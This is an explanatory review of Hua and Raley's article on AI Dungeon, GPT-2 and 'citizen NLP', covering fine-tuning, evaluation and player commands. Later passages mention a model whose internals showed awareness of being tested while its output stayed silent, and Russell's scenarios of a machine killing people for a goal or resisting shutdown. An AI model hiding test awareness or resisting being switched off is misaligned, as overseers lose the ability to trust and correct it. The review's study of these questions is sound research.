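# "Playing With Unicorns: AI Dungeon and Citizen NLP" by Minh Hua and Rita Raley

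## The article, its authors and the game it studies

"Playing With Unicorns: AI Dungeon and Citizen NLP" is an article by Minh Hua and Rita Raley, published in late 2020 in *Digital Humanities Quarterly* (volume 14, number 4), a journal for work that combines computing and the humanities. It is about AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story in response to what the player types. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hua and Raley argue that players were also testing the model, by steering it and judging what it wrote, in ways that reading its code or scoring it on standard tasks could not match. They call this activity "citizen NLP", after natural language processing, the field that builds and studies programs that handle human language. They offer it as a supplement to expert evaluation.

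Both authors were at the University of California, Santa Barbara, when the article came out. UC Santa Barbara lists Raley as a professor of English who also holds appointments in film and media studies, comparative literature and global studies. The article is one of several she has written on machine learning from a humanities perspective. Hua, the first author, had moved to Johns Hopkins University by the time the pair published *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (Hua and Raley, 2023). That paper maps the program code around the same language model and uses AI Dungeon as one of two case studies.

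Hua and Raley had little earlier scholarship on the game to draw on. The only other humanities account they knew of was a short talk that Mark Sample gave at the Modern Language Association convention in January 2020 and posted on his blog, Sample Reality. In the game, Sample had eaten a dragon and then flown its corpse to Seattle. He observed that the program was good at grammar but weaker on ontology, meaning what sorts of things exist and what one can do with them. He called the game "a perfect object of study for so many disciplines in the humanities". Hua and Raley quote this remark and set out to show why it is true.

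### How a language model writes

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next, a piece being a word or part of one. 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of AI Dungeon, illustrates this with the unfinished question "Would you prefer chicken or...". The model gives high probability to "beef" and "fish" and very little to words that have nothing to do with food, because the human writing it learned from seldom continues that way. The program picks one candidate, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the slightly longer text. In symbols, the probability of a whole passage is a product of such steps:

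P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is one piece of text and the vertical bar means "given". No separate part of the program stores the plot or lists what the hero is carrying. If the hero still has a sword on the next page, that is because the earlier text makes a sword probable in the later text.

If the program always picks the most probable candidate, it tends to produce flat, repetitive prose, and Hua and Raley cite research which found that some randomness gives better results. For its published samples, OpenAI, which made the model behind AI Dungeon, used top-k sampling, in which the program discards all but the k most probable candidates (OpenAI set k at 40) and draws one of those left at random, favouring the likelier ones.

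The probabilities come from the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. The model predicts the next word in existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts, and it also changes the weights. The context is the text the model receives as input when it writes. Changing the context alters the output but leaves the weights as they were. Someone who wants pirate stories could fine-tune a model on pirate stories, after which it would tend to write about pirates whatever the opening. They could also simply begin the text aboard a pirate ship, which works for as long as that opening stays in the context. A player typing into AI Dungeon is changing the context, which affects how literally one can take Hua and Raley when they write of players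 "training" the system.

### GPT-2 and the unicorns

The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. To find pages that somebody had thought worth reading, OpenAI followed links from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval by other users.

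In February, OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It called this decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Researchers instead got a much smaller version, which OpenAI first said had 117 million parameters and later said had 124 million. MIT Technology Review noted that this version was 8% of the full model's size.

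Outsiders therefore had to judge the large model from what OpenAI chose to publish about it. Hua and Raley write that outsiders had only the company's text samples to go on, which is slightly overstated, because OpenAI also published test scores. For example, the model scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and humans score above 92%. But people remembered the samples rather than the scores, and they remembered one sample in particular.

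For that sample, OpenAI's researchers wrote a two-sentence opening in the style of a news report about scientists finding, in an unexplored valley in the Andes, a herd of unicorns that spoke perfect English. GPT-2 continued the story for several paragraphs. It invented an evolutionary biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, had him climb a peak of rock and silver snow, named the species "Ovid's Unicorn" and quoted him on the animals' origins. The continuity of subject and tone was startling for a program of early 2019, but the errors are easy to find. The unicorns have four horns, the mystery of the newly discovered herd has lasted "almost two centuries", and the unicorns' perfect English becomes something like a dialect.

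OpenAI picked the unicorn story as the best of ten attempts. It admitted in a footnote to "some meta-cherry-picking", though it thought its samples were not too unrepresentative. It estimated that the model produced something reasonable about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and did worse on technical or esoteric ones. Hua and Raley took their title from the story, and they also gave its opening to AI Dungeon and played on from there. They wanted to know what a reader could learn from a model by working through a story with it line by line, which a finished and selected sample does not show.

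In May 2019 OpenAI released a medium version of GPT-2 (355 million parameters by the later count) and adopted the name "staged release" for its plan to give people time to assess each size before the next one arrived. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. By then the case for holding back the largest version was weaker, because OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

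OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the output of each model size. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the medium one 6.07. The small difference between the top two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although another group of partners had shown that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist positions. In February, OpenAI had listed writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition as the good uses it could foresee, but had not included games.

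### From a hackathon to a million players

Nick Walton had the idea for AI Dungeon in March 2019 at a hackathon, a short programming contest. He was a student at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah, where he worked in the Perception, Control and Cognition Lab, and he had recently begun to play *Dungeons & Dragons* with his brothers. In that game, a human "dungeon master" describes a world and improvises a response to anything the players do. Computer games had never offered that freedom, and Walton wanted to see whether GPT-2 could act as the dungeon master.

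The version Walton put online that spring used the smallest GPT-2. Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019) explained that he wrote the first couple of sentences and the verbs for the possible actions by hand, and the model wrote the rest. At each turn the program gave the model the opening, the latest block of story and the player's last action as context. Players could not type freely. They chose from a short menu of options completed by the model, which might include attacking with a slice of bread. A couple of thousand people tried it. Walton conceded that the program was far from able to run a game for a group.

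When the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 was released in November, Walton used it to replace the menu with a blank line where the player could write anything. He fine-tuned the model on stories from Chooseyourstory.com, a site where amateurs publish branching fiction. *Here Be Dragons*, a short item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts this material at 30 megabytes, less than a thousandth of what GPT-2 had first been trained on. Walton arranged it as one long file that alternated second-person narration ("You are a survivor...") with a player's actions, and the model learned the pattern. He had not asked the site's writers, and according to *50 Years of Text Games*, some were upset to find their stories in a public code repository and later noticed their characters' names in other people's adventures.

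Ordinary code processed the text passing between the player and the model. Walton told Harris, in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2* (2020), that his code trimmed unfinished sentences from the output and recast the player's input in the second person. It also supplied the model with context. Hua and Raley write that the game at its release supplied up to the last eight exchanges between player and program, while in *Here Be Dragons* Walton describes the previous ten prompts plus the opening statement. In either case, the model received much more of the story than in the spring version, but anything older than that window had no effect on new output unless the game deliberately kept it.

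Walton had particular trouble with repetition. A sentence that has just appeared twice in the context is more likely to appear again, so a model can get stuck in a loop. He added a penalty on words the model had already used, which partly worked. On the game's release page, AI Dungeon 2 (2019), one player reported typing "find wine" and getting the same sentence about drinking more wine until the output ended. The player then typed "debug this program", and the model generated several statements that the program worked perfectly.

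Walton released the new version as AI Dungeon 2 on 5 December 2019. It ran in Google Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's computers free of charge, so players didn't have to buy the graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory that Walton said they would need to run the game at home. Colab downloaded the 5-gigabyte model file whenever someone started a session, and Google billed the game's host for the transfer. Players soon reported error messages on the release page, and Walton replied that the file had hit its download limit. The game had 100,000 players within a week, and the BYU lab, which was paying for the downloads, had to shut it down that same week.

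Accounts of the bill differ. Hua and Raley put it at $50,000 within three days. Walton told Harris a month after the launch that it was "over $20,000" within a few days, and a commenter on the release page, citing Walton's Twitter feed, mentioned about $10,000 a day. Walton gives the fullest account in 50 Years of Text Games. He recalls that the lab accepted the early charges, grew nervous at $15,000, agreed at $20,000 that something had to be done and prepared to shut the game down at $30,000, with the total ending at $50,000. The lower figure he gave Harris may therefore have been a partial total. The same history gives a price of 30 to 40 cents per transfer, so $50,000 would pay for between 125,000 and 167,000 sessions and $20,000 for between 50,000 and 67,000. Both ranges are plausible for a game with that many players, some of whom came back more than once.

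Hua and Raley are more interested in how players responded to the shutdown. Within 12 hours, they report, players had set up a way to pass the model file directly from one computer to another, so that no single host had to pay for every download. (50 Years of Text Games reports that Walton worked on this with fans and says only that it took days.) Hua and Raley see this as early evidence that the game's community was willing to work on its underlying technology as well as play with it. This was not a lasting solution for people who found Colab intimidating, however, and Walton founded a company, Latitude, with his brother Alan to run the game through a website and phone apps. By mid-February 2020 the game had more than a million players.

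The article is about this GPT-2 game as it stood between December 2019 and the middle of 2020. OpenAI announced GPT-3, a successor with 175 billion parameters, on 28 May 2020, when Hua and Raley were finishing the article, and they discuss it only in the notes and a brief closing section. Janelle Shane, a researcher and writer who had played the game as a goose in December 2019, did so again in July 2020, by which time Latitude had begun to offer GPT-3 to paying subscribers. She told Publishers Weekly, in *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), that "the difference in coherence is striking".

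## The argument: why code and benchmark scores are not enough

Shane reached her verdict on GPT-3 by playing with it. Hua and Raley argue for judgements of this kind by first criticising the two more established methods, reading code and scoring models on benchmarks.

### Reading the code

Critical code studies is a humanities method that reads program code as a cultural text. Hua and Raley regard *10 PRINT* (2012) as the standard that the field still measures itself by. In that book Nick Montfort and colleagues write at length about one line of BASIC for a 1980s home computer:

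10 PRINT CHR$(205.5+RND(1)); : GOTO 10

The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1, adds it to 205.5 and drops the fraction, which leaves 205 or 206, the codes for two diagonal strokes. It prints the stroke and starts again, so a maze fills the screen until somebody interrupts the program. Anyone who understands the line of code knows everything the program can do, even though nobody can predict the maze.

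A reader of GPT-2's code learns far less. Hua and Raley explain this by distinguishing programmed code from a trained system. The code specifies the calculations, but the training data determines the numbers that go into them, and people then use the result in ways its makers didn't plan. Hua and Raley also contrast the determinism of ordinary programs with the randomness of a language model. This is less convincing, because *10 PRINT* is random too. They concede in a note that GPT-2 gives repeatable results if the program fixes its random choices and always takes the most likely word. One could then do a close reading of that version, though they think this would "miss the forest for a tree branch".

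The better reason for looking beyond the code is that the model's behaviour depends on its weights, and Hua and Raley later found good evidence for this. AI Dungeon's public code included an almost exact copy of OpenAI's code for GPT-2. But OpenAI's model continued a news report as a news report, while the game's model had learned to address the player as "you" and narrate an adventure. Comparing the two copies of the code would not explain this difference.

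That discovery comes from *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*, the 2023 article in which they applied critical code studies to a language model after all. They distinguish "core" code, which computes the model's predictions, from "ancillary" code, which passes text in and out of the model and which any developer can replace. Of the five Python files in OpenAI's release, model.py is core and the two scripts for generating samples are ancillary. The other two, one that picks the next word and one that converts between words and numbers, fall somewhere in between.

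Hua and Raley read both classes and get much further with the ancillary code. One line of model.py, for example, computes how strongly a unit in the network responds to an input x:

0.5x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³)))

They remark that this is easier to follow as a formula than as code. Even a reader who follows it perfectly is no closer to knowing why GPT-2 gave its unicorns four horns. In the ancillary code, by contrast, they find decisions that people could have made differently. If a user of one OpenAI script sets the number of samples to zero, the program generates text until someone stops it or the computer runs out of memory or power. A filter in AI Dungeon replaces 114 profanities with asterisks. Visitors to *This Word Does Not Exist*, a site that uses GPT-2 to invent dictionary entries, could hardly have guessed that its makers screened the output against 5,763,399 words and phrases,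 among them "and guards" and "more complex".

This is a real revision of Hua and Raley's 2020 claim that studying AI Dungeon's code alone would not reveal much. Reading the code is a more reliable way to learn what the game censors and how its commands work than playing it. However, their scheme has no clear place for the weights. They write that fine-tuning alters the core code, but it leaves model.py unchanged and alters the numbers that model.py uses. They also admit that a future scholar who had the code without the weights could do little with it. Their original objection still holds when the question is why the model writes what it does.

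### Scoring the output

Hua and Raley reason that if nobody can fully explain a model, evaluation is "the next best thing". Researchers usually evaluate models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The standard one in 2020 was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which combined nine sets of tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is acceptable English. Models soon scored higher than people on it. When Hua and Raley looked at the public leaderboard, the human baseline ranked 12th out of 33, and researchers had already built a harder version called SuperGLUE.

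Hua and Raley object that a model can only succeed or fail at a GLUE task. This is a simplification, since one of the nine tasks is to rate how similar two sentences are. But GLUE questions do have correct answers, unlike the next turn of a story. GPT-2 did not appear on the GLUE leaderboard. OpenAI had left that test for future work, and Hua and Raley attribute the absence to the model's main strength, which was writing.

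For generated text, researchers had metrics that count matching words. The best known is BLEU, which they use to compare a machine translation with one by a human translator:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the output that also occur in the human-written reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. BP is a penalty for output that is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "The knight draws her sword". The output "The knight draws her bath" matches on four of five words, three of four pairs, two of three triples and one of two four-word sequences, so it scores about 0.67. "The knight unsheathes her blade" means the same as the reference but shares no three-word sequence with it, so it scores zero. Researchers normally pool the counts over many sentences, which makes such misleading scores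 less common. Still, Hua and Raley have reason to quote the computer scientist Ehud Reiter, who wrote in 2017 that what matters is whether a system produces good texts, not its BLEU score.

AI Dungeon presents a more basic difficulty, because there is no reference text to compare its output with. A model trained to write like Shakespeare can be compared with Shakespeare. Hua and Raley mention one called "Deep-speare", whose sonnets crowdworkers could distinguish from human-written ones no better than by guessing, with 50% accuracy. The 8 million web pages GPT-2 was trained on have no common style to imitate, and the player can change the subject at every turn, so nobody can write out the right responses in advance.

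Hua and Raley consider other ways to evaluate AI Dungeon. A critic could ask whether it produces good mystery or weak fantasy, or a programmer could calculate how closely its output matches the stories used for fine-tuning. They find both approaches too limited because the game's stories shift between genres and players keep finding new uses for it. They also cite Jorge Luis Borges's story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*", in which a modern writer produces passages identical to Cervantes's that nevertheless mean something different. If a text's quality depends partly on who wrote it and when, it cannot be determined by comparing words alone.

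The objection is sound for GLUE and BLEU, but there are other ways to evaluate a model. Reiter himself recommended checking metrics against studies with human readers. The Cornell survey of how credible people found GPT-2's output used no reference text. Hua and Raley reply that ratings of readability or likeability are subjective, so researchers have to crowdsource a consensus. But players' judgements are also subjective, and they are harder to compare because every player is judging a different story. The advantage of play is that a player who notices a mistake can go back, change a word and see whether the mistake returns, which a survey respondent can't do.

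### What "citizen NLP" means

Hua and Raley first demand that they and their fellow humanists take part in research projects from the initial idea through to training and evaluation, rather than turn up at the end to judge a model's output "as if judging entries for a creative writing award". AI Dungeon is an awkward example, since a computer science student built it without humanists. But it does give them a model they can work on directly, as Hua and Raley did in some small trials.

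Hua and Raley's wider demand is for citizen NLP, a phrase they put in their title but never define. They first use it at the end of the introduction, where they present AI Dungeon as a step towards a more accessible, "user-oriented" NLP at a time when large models need computers beyond most people's means. They use it again when discussing the "remember" command, which lets a player keep chosen facts in the context permanently. They call this a hobbyist's solution to a pressing research problem and see in it the value of citizen NLP. In a note, they add that the game's editing and revision tools are essential to its standing as a model of citizen NLP. In the closing section, they say that citizen NLP is fundamental to "maintaining public purchase" on the fast development of machine learning.

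These passages suggest that citizen NLP is the hands-on testing, steering and judging of language models by people outside laboratories, using tools simple and cheap enough for them, to keep some public influence over the technology. It is less clear who the citizens are. Walton and his team wrote the "remember" command, which changes what every player can do, whereas the players make edits that each change a single story.

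The name "citizen NLP" recalls citizen science, in which volunteers help with research, and Hua and Raley compare AI Dungeon with *Borderlands Science*, a puzzle game whose players contribute to mapping the microbes of the human gut. But the scientists behind that game set the puzzle and collect the answers, whereas AI Dungeon's players decided for themselves what to try, and most of what they found stayed in private sessions or on forums. Hua and Raley say they are not trying to formalise a method, so it is hard to say what would count as a result in citizen NLP, or who would check it.

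Hua and Raley draw on Colin Milburn's *Mondo Nano* (2015), a study of play in nanotechnology, to explain how untrained people could learn from the game. Milburn describes play as learning and experimenting from the bottom up, a little at a time. He argues that having fun becomes "a significant alternative to having formal expertise" where nobody can hope to master a subject. This suits a language model rather well, since in 2020 even experts could not predict what GPT-2 would write. Hua and Raley go beyond Milburn's point about learning when they describe the game as a mask for the real work of training, evaluating and improving a model. For playing the game to improve a model, someone would have to collect what the players learn and act on it.

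Players may also learn the wrong things. Hua and Raley hope for an equivalent of what Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a scholar of games and software, calls the "SimCity effect", in which playing a game teaches people how a complicated program works. In a note, they raise the opposite case, which he calls the "Eliza effect", in which people believe that an interactive system is more intelligent or complex than it is, but they are unsure whether it applies to GPT-2. If a character's name survives for ten turns, a player may think the model has a memory when the name has only remained in the context. Briefly reading the game's code would do more to correct this mistake than playing for another hour.

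They also cite in support Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who told an audience at their university in 2018 that people don't really understand something until they build it. This is a better argument for hobbyists like Walton than for his players, who build stories with a model someone else made.

Hua and Raley also give a political reason for involving the public. They write that the initial training data for GPT-2 and GPT-3 is "ours", so we have a stake in what companies do with it and in which kinds of language become the norm in the models' output. OpenAI's researchers thanked the millions of people whose writing they used to train GPT-3, and Hua and Raley contrast this with AI Dungeon, which invites people to keep judging the result. This is a reason to give people a say even if they are poor evaluators, so it doesn't show that play is a good way to evaluate the models.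 "Ours" also doesn't cover everyone equally, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English-language pages that Reddit users had picked out.

Hua and Raley vary in how much weight they give play. In the introduction, they write that it does not displace scholarly assessment and "functions as a supplement" to it. Later they conclude that the best evaluation is done "by and with" AI Dungeon itself. The introduction's version is easier to defend. Players may find a failure that no researcher thought to test for, but someone still has to put the same question to several models many times to find out how common the failure is. Hua and Raley seem to recognise this when they call for an evaluation scheme that can scale and keep up with the field, and describe such a scheme as a unicorn.

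### Later humanities work and the study of model internals

Humanities scholars now call much of this work "critical AI". *Critical AI* (Raley and Rhee, 2023), the introduction to a special issue of *American Literature*, describes a field that combines explanation with critique, whose members need to understand how machine learning works, how it affects society and where it came from, and should learn partly by using it. The introduction cites Milburn's book as a precedent for this hands-on approach, so "Playing With Unicorns" now looks like an early example of the field.

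In *Critical Machine Learning Studies*, an interview about a working group at the University of California, Offert and Raley say that too much of the field interprets what people say about AI and too little examines actual systems. They want scholars to study specific models at specific moments, as "snapshots", because a finding about one model may no longer hold once its makers have scaled it up. Likewise, some of what players learned about GPT-2 was out of date within months, when subscribers began to play with GPT-3.

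Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) have since developed the demand that humanists take part from the start into a detailed proposal. In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, they ask technical researchers to include humanities scholars in a project's first phases, credit them as co-authors and pay for their time. They fear that computer scientists will otherwise take over the ideas while the departments that produced them go without resources. But their case rests on trained expertise and gives amateurs little part, so Hua and Raley's proposal was more radical in that respect.

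Klein and colleagues also complicate the claim that the training data is "ours". They note that writers of fan fiction may publish on the open web and still expect privacy within a close community, and they advise researchers to ask whose knowledge a model draws on and whether the researchers are authorised to use it. The amateur writers on Chooseyourstory.com could have asked Walton the same thing. Klein and colleagues also recommend preferring small models with carefully chosen data, which would ease the problem of missing reference texts. They mention a model that Ted Underwood and collaborators are training only on nineteenth-century English writing. Critics could at least compare its output with a definite body of text.

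Hua and Raley doubted that anyone could fully explain a model from the inside, and the question is still open. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, long aimed to understand their mechanisms fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models, so the change does not in itself show that a full explanation is impossible. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

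Partial tools are already useful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity, although nothing in the training directly requires it to be faithful or readable. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

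Researchers at the company Goodfire are more optimistic about understanding the internals. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond. If this holds up, Hua and Raley's claim that the internals are hard to study will need to be narrower. Their point about use would still hold, because we could describe every neuron and still not know what a million players will type.

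The interpretability work also points to a weakness in citizen NLP. One reason Lindsey gives for looking inside models is that their output may become a poorer guide to what they are doing, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. People playing a text game have only that output to study, while Anthropic's researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity.

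## What scholars found by playing and retraining the model

Hua and Raley played AI Dungeon, which changed only the model's context, and also retrained GPT-2, changing its weights. These trials are their most direct evidence that people can learn about a language model by using and retraining it.

### Retraining GPT-2

Hua and Raley retrained the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a free tool by Max Woolf that requires only a few button presses. They kept the default settings and focused on choosing and formatting the training text.

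Hua and Raley took their first text from an online version of Borges's "The Library of Babel", a story about a library that holds every possible combination of 25 symbols, so that nearly all its books are gibberish. After fine-tuning on an excerpt, GPT-2 produced "what can only be called garbage". They then asked whether an hour of training on gibberish could override the model's original training on 40 gigabytes of mostly sensible English. It could, and the model continued even sensible prompts with nonsense.

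They say the gibberish taught them about overfitting, in which a model matches a small training set so closely that it does badly on anything else. The model may well have overfitted, but its output doesn't show this, because a model trained on gibberish should produce gibberish whether or not it overfits. A better check would have been to compare how well the model predicted the excerpt with how well it predicted other pages from the same library. Random pages have almost no patterns in common, so a much better score on the excerpt would have meant that the model had memorised it.

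The randomness may also explain why sensible prompts stopped working. The preceding words help to predict the next one in English but not in random text, so fine-tuning on random text pushes the weights towards ignoring the context. Hua and Raley conclude that the model can "forget all of its training", which goes further than their evidence. A model may stop writing English while its weights still hold much of what it needs to do so. They could have checked by retraining it on English and seeing how quickly it recovered.

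Hua and Raley also fine-tuned GPT-2 on visual poems (poems whose lines form a shape on the page) by George Herbert, Lewis Carroll and Lorna Dee Cervantes. Its output kept the look of the poems but used new words. The model could do this because it predicts spaces and line breaks in the same way as words. Part of the result also came from how they prepared the poems, using a borrowed formatting trick to force line breaks.

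Hua and Raley tried to get a new "Jabberwocky" and failed, and they concluded that they would have needed far more nonsense literature. That is plausible because Carroll's invented words follow English spelling and sit inside ordinary English grammar, so a model has to break some patterns and keep others, which is harder than scattering letters at random. But the explanation remains a guess, since they didn't try a larger collection.

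Hua and Raley admit that these trials are "not groundbreaking" and value them mainly as exercises. They published the settings for the visual poetry trial so others could repeat it. They exaggerate a little when they write that in mid-2019 anyone could retrain a 5-gigabyte model in an hour for free. The full GPT-2 was about that size, but OpenAI didn't release it until November, and Hua and Raley's own trials used a model with less than a quarter as many parameters.

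### Playing "Ovid's Blood"

Hua and Raley began an adventure they call "Ovid's Blood" from OpenAI's unicorn prompt. In the first run, the model introduced an explorer who massacred the herd. They went back a few lines and tried to play the sole surviving unicorn, out for revenge, but the model kept writing the player as human, even after they edited the story to state that the explorer was talking to a unicorn. They then returned to the opening prompt and played the version they published, in which an American inventor makes a weapon from unicorn blood. In another session, they told the game to remember that the player was a unicorn, and the model then wrote plausibly about a nonhuman hero.

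They did all this with three commands, each of which changed the context. At launch, the game gave the model up to the last eight exchanges, so on a player's twelfth move the model received exchanges 4 to 11, followed by the new input.

"Revert" deletes the most recent exchanges. If a player at exchange 11 goes back two turns, exchanges 10 and 11 disappear, and the eight-exchange context window again includes exchanges 2 and 3, which had dropped out. "Alter" lets the player replace words in the game's output. The model continues from the new wording, and nothing in the context marks it as a human edit. After eight more exchanges, the edited passage leaves the window and affects the story only through the later text it influenced. "Remember" keeps a fact chosen by the player in every context.

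This is a likely reason for the unicorn's difficulties. Hua and Raley note that the game defaulted to a human male player. One altered line had to outweigh that tendency and everything else in the window, whereas a fact repeated at every turn through "remember" has a steadier influence. But they tried the command in a different session, with a different story, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. They also mention that Shane became a dragon in the game and ate the moon, so the model could handle a nonhuman hero in some stories.

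The short window was a familiar weakness. Game Developer, which published Harris's interview with Walton, noted that the launch version "occasionally loses track of situations over multiple turns". Latitude later automated part of the solution. According to its player guide, *Playing AI Dungeon*, after a player has taken 12 actions, the game sends the oldest six, with the model's responses, to a second model that summarises them. The game stores these summaries and retrieves them later. This saves players the work of choosing which details to keep, as they did with "remember", but leaves that choice to a model.

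### One pronoun and the "randomness" setting

In Hua and Raley's clearest example of "alter", they changed the inventor's gender. They had not specified one, but the model wrote "The inventor succeeds, but unfortunately his invention,". They changed "his" to "her", and the model later wrote that the inventor announces "she has bred the first unicorn calves". They regard the original "his" as a textbook case of the bias that leads models to associate doctors with men and nurses with women.

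Any competent language model would probably have used "she" later, because "her" in the context makes "she" more likely. The weights stayed the same, so the next player to write about an inventor would have met the same tendency. Hua and Raley accept this, saying they are "under no illusions" about correcting the model's biases comprehensively. They claim only that a player can train a system to "(appear to) think differently".

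Edits would have a lasting effect if developers trained a model on them, and Hua and Raley suggest that text written jointly by players and the model could serve as training data. They also describe a "contributor studio" where players could label quests, characters and the difficulty of actions, and pop-ups that asked players to rate the game with words such as "great" or "offensive". Walton had said that his team used explicit feedback and players' behaviour to judge whether a version of the model was working. Players could therefore help improve the model, but the article has no example of a player's correction that changed its weights.

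The original "his" is also weak evidence of bias on its own. The game picks words partly by chance, so "his" would have come up half the time even if the model gave both pronouns the same probability. The model's weights were public, so Hua and Raley could have checked the two probabilities directly.

Players could control how much chance was involved through a setting labelled "randomness", which researchers call temperature. The model gives each candidate for the next piece of text a score, z, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

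pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of candidate i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose the story has reached "You draw your" and the only candidates are "sword", "lantern" and "bathtub", with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | sword | lantern | bathtub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

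At a temperature near zero, the program almost always chooses the sword. At very high temperatures, the three words become almost equally likely. In their 2023 article, Hua and Raley reproduce an OpenAI script that loads the weights from a saved file and passes the context and the temperature to the text-generating function as separate inputs. A player who moves the "randomness" setting therefore changes a number that researchers also adjust, without retraining the model. Players can learn something real about language models from this setting, although its label doesn't show the formula.

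Chance also makes it hard to learn from "revert". Suppose an opening leads to a massacre in 20% of runs. A player who gets the massacre, changes a word and tries again has an 80% chance of avoiding it even if the change made no difference. To find out whether the change mattered, the player would have to run both versions many times and count the massacres.

Hua and Raley report single runs, without controls or scores. A single run can show that something is possible, for instance that an hour of fine-tuning can make GPT-2 continue sensible text with nonsense, but not how often it happens or why. Their trials are also weak evidence of what the average player would learn, because both were researchers who came with questions about language models.

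### "Revert" and Stuart Russell's argument

Hua and Raley also argue that "revert", which lets players take back any step, makes AI Dungeon a compelling model of an ethical approach to AI that "prioritizes means over outcomes". They cite Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as calling for the field to reorient itself on this basis, and mention his warning that a machine told to solve global warming might do so by killing everyone.

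Russell does use that example, but he draws a different lesson from it, which is that restricting the means doesn't help much if the objective is wrong. In a radio interview reported by Inverse, he imagined a system told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, which decides that the easiest way is to get rid of people. If its makers forbade it to kill anyone, he said, it might persuade people to have fewer children and reach the same result more slowly.

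In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traces the problem to the usual definition of machine intelligence, which measures how well a machine's actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. He proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. This is still a theory about achieving good outcomes, in which the machine defers to people because it is unsure which outcomes they want.

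Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives an example. Robbie, a robot, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. It estimates that the room's value to her lies between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask her first. If every value in the range is equally likely, she will refuse 40% of the time, for a value of 0, and accept 60% of the time, for an average value of +30. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, which beats booking the room without asking. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action to the human,

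E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value. The left side is the value of letting a well-informed human decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Russell and his collaborators developed the idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), where a robot can bypass human oversight, switch itself off or let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot has a positive incentive to leave the switch alone if the human is reasonably rational and the robot is uncertain what the human wants.

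"Revert" has little in common with this. The program around GPT-2 deletes text, and the model can't interfere. GPT-2 doesn't estimate what the player wants or choose to let the player decide. Russell is concerned with machines that could interfere. He explains in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on the book, that a superintelligent machine with a fixed objective would take steps to avoid being switched off, because it would otherwise fail at its task. An undo button on a text generator doesn't show how to prevent that.

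A deleted line could be evidence of what the player wants, but "Revert" only removes it from the context. Learning from such evidence is central to Russell's approach and to later work that builds on it, such as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), in which a robot infers a human's values from the human's preferences between actions. Taking back a sentence in a story is also much easier than taking back an action in the world. The comparison holds only in that a person can review each small step and has the last word, which is a sensible design principle but not Russell's theory.

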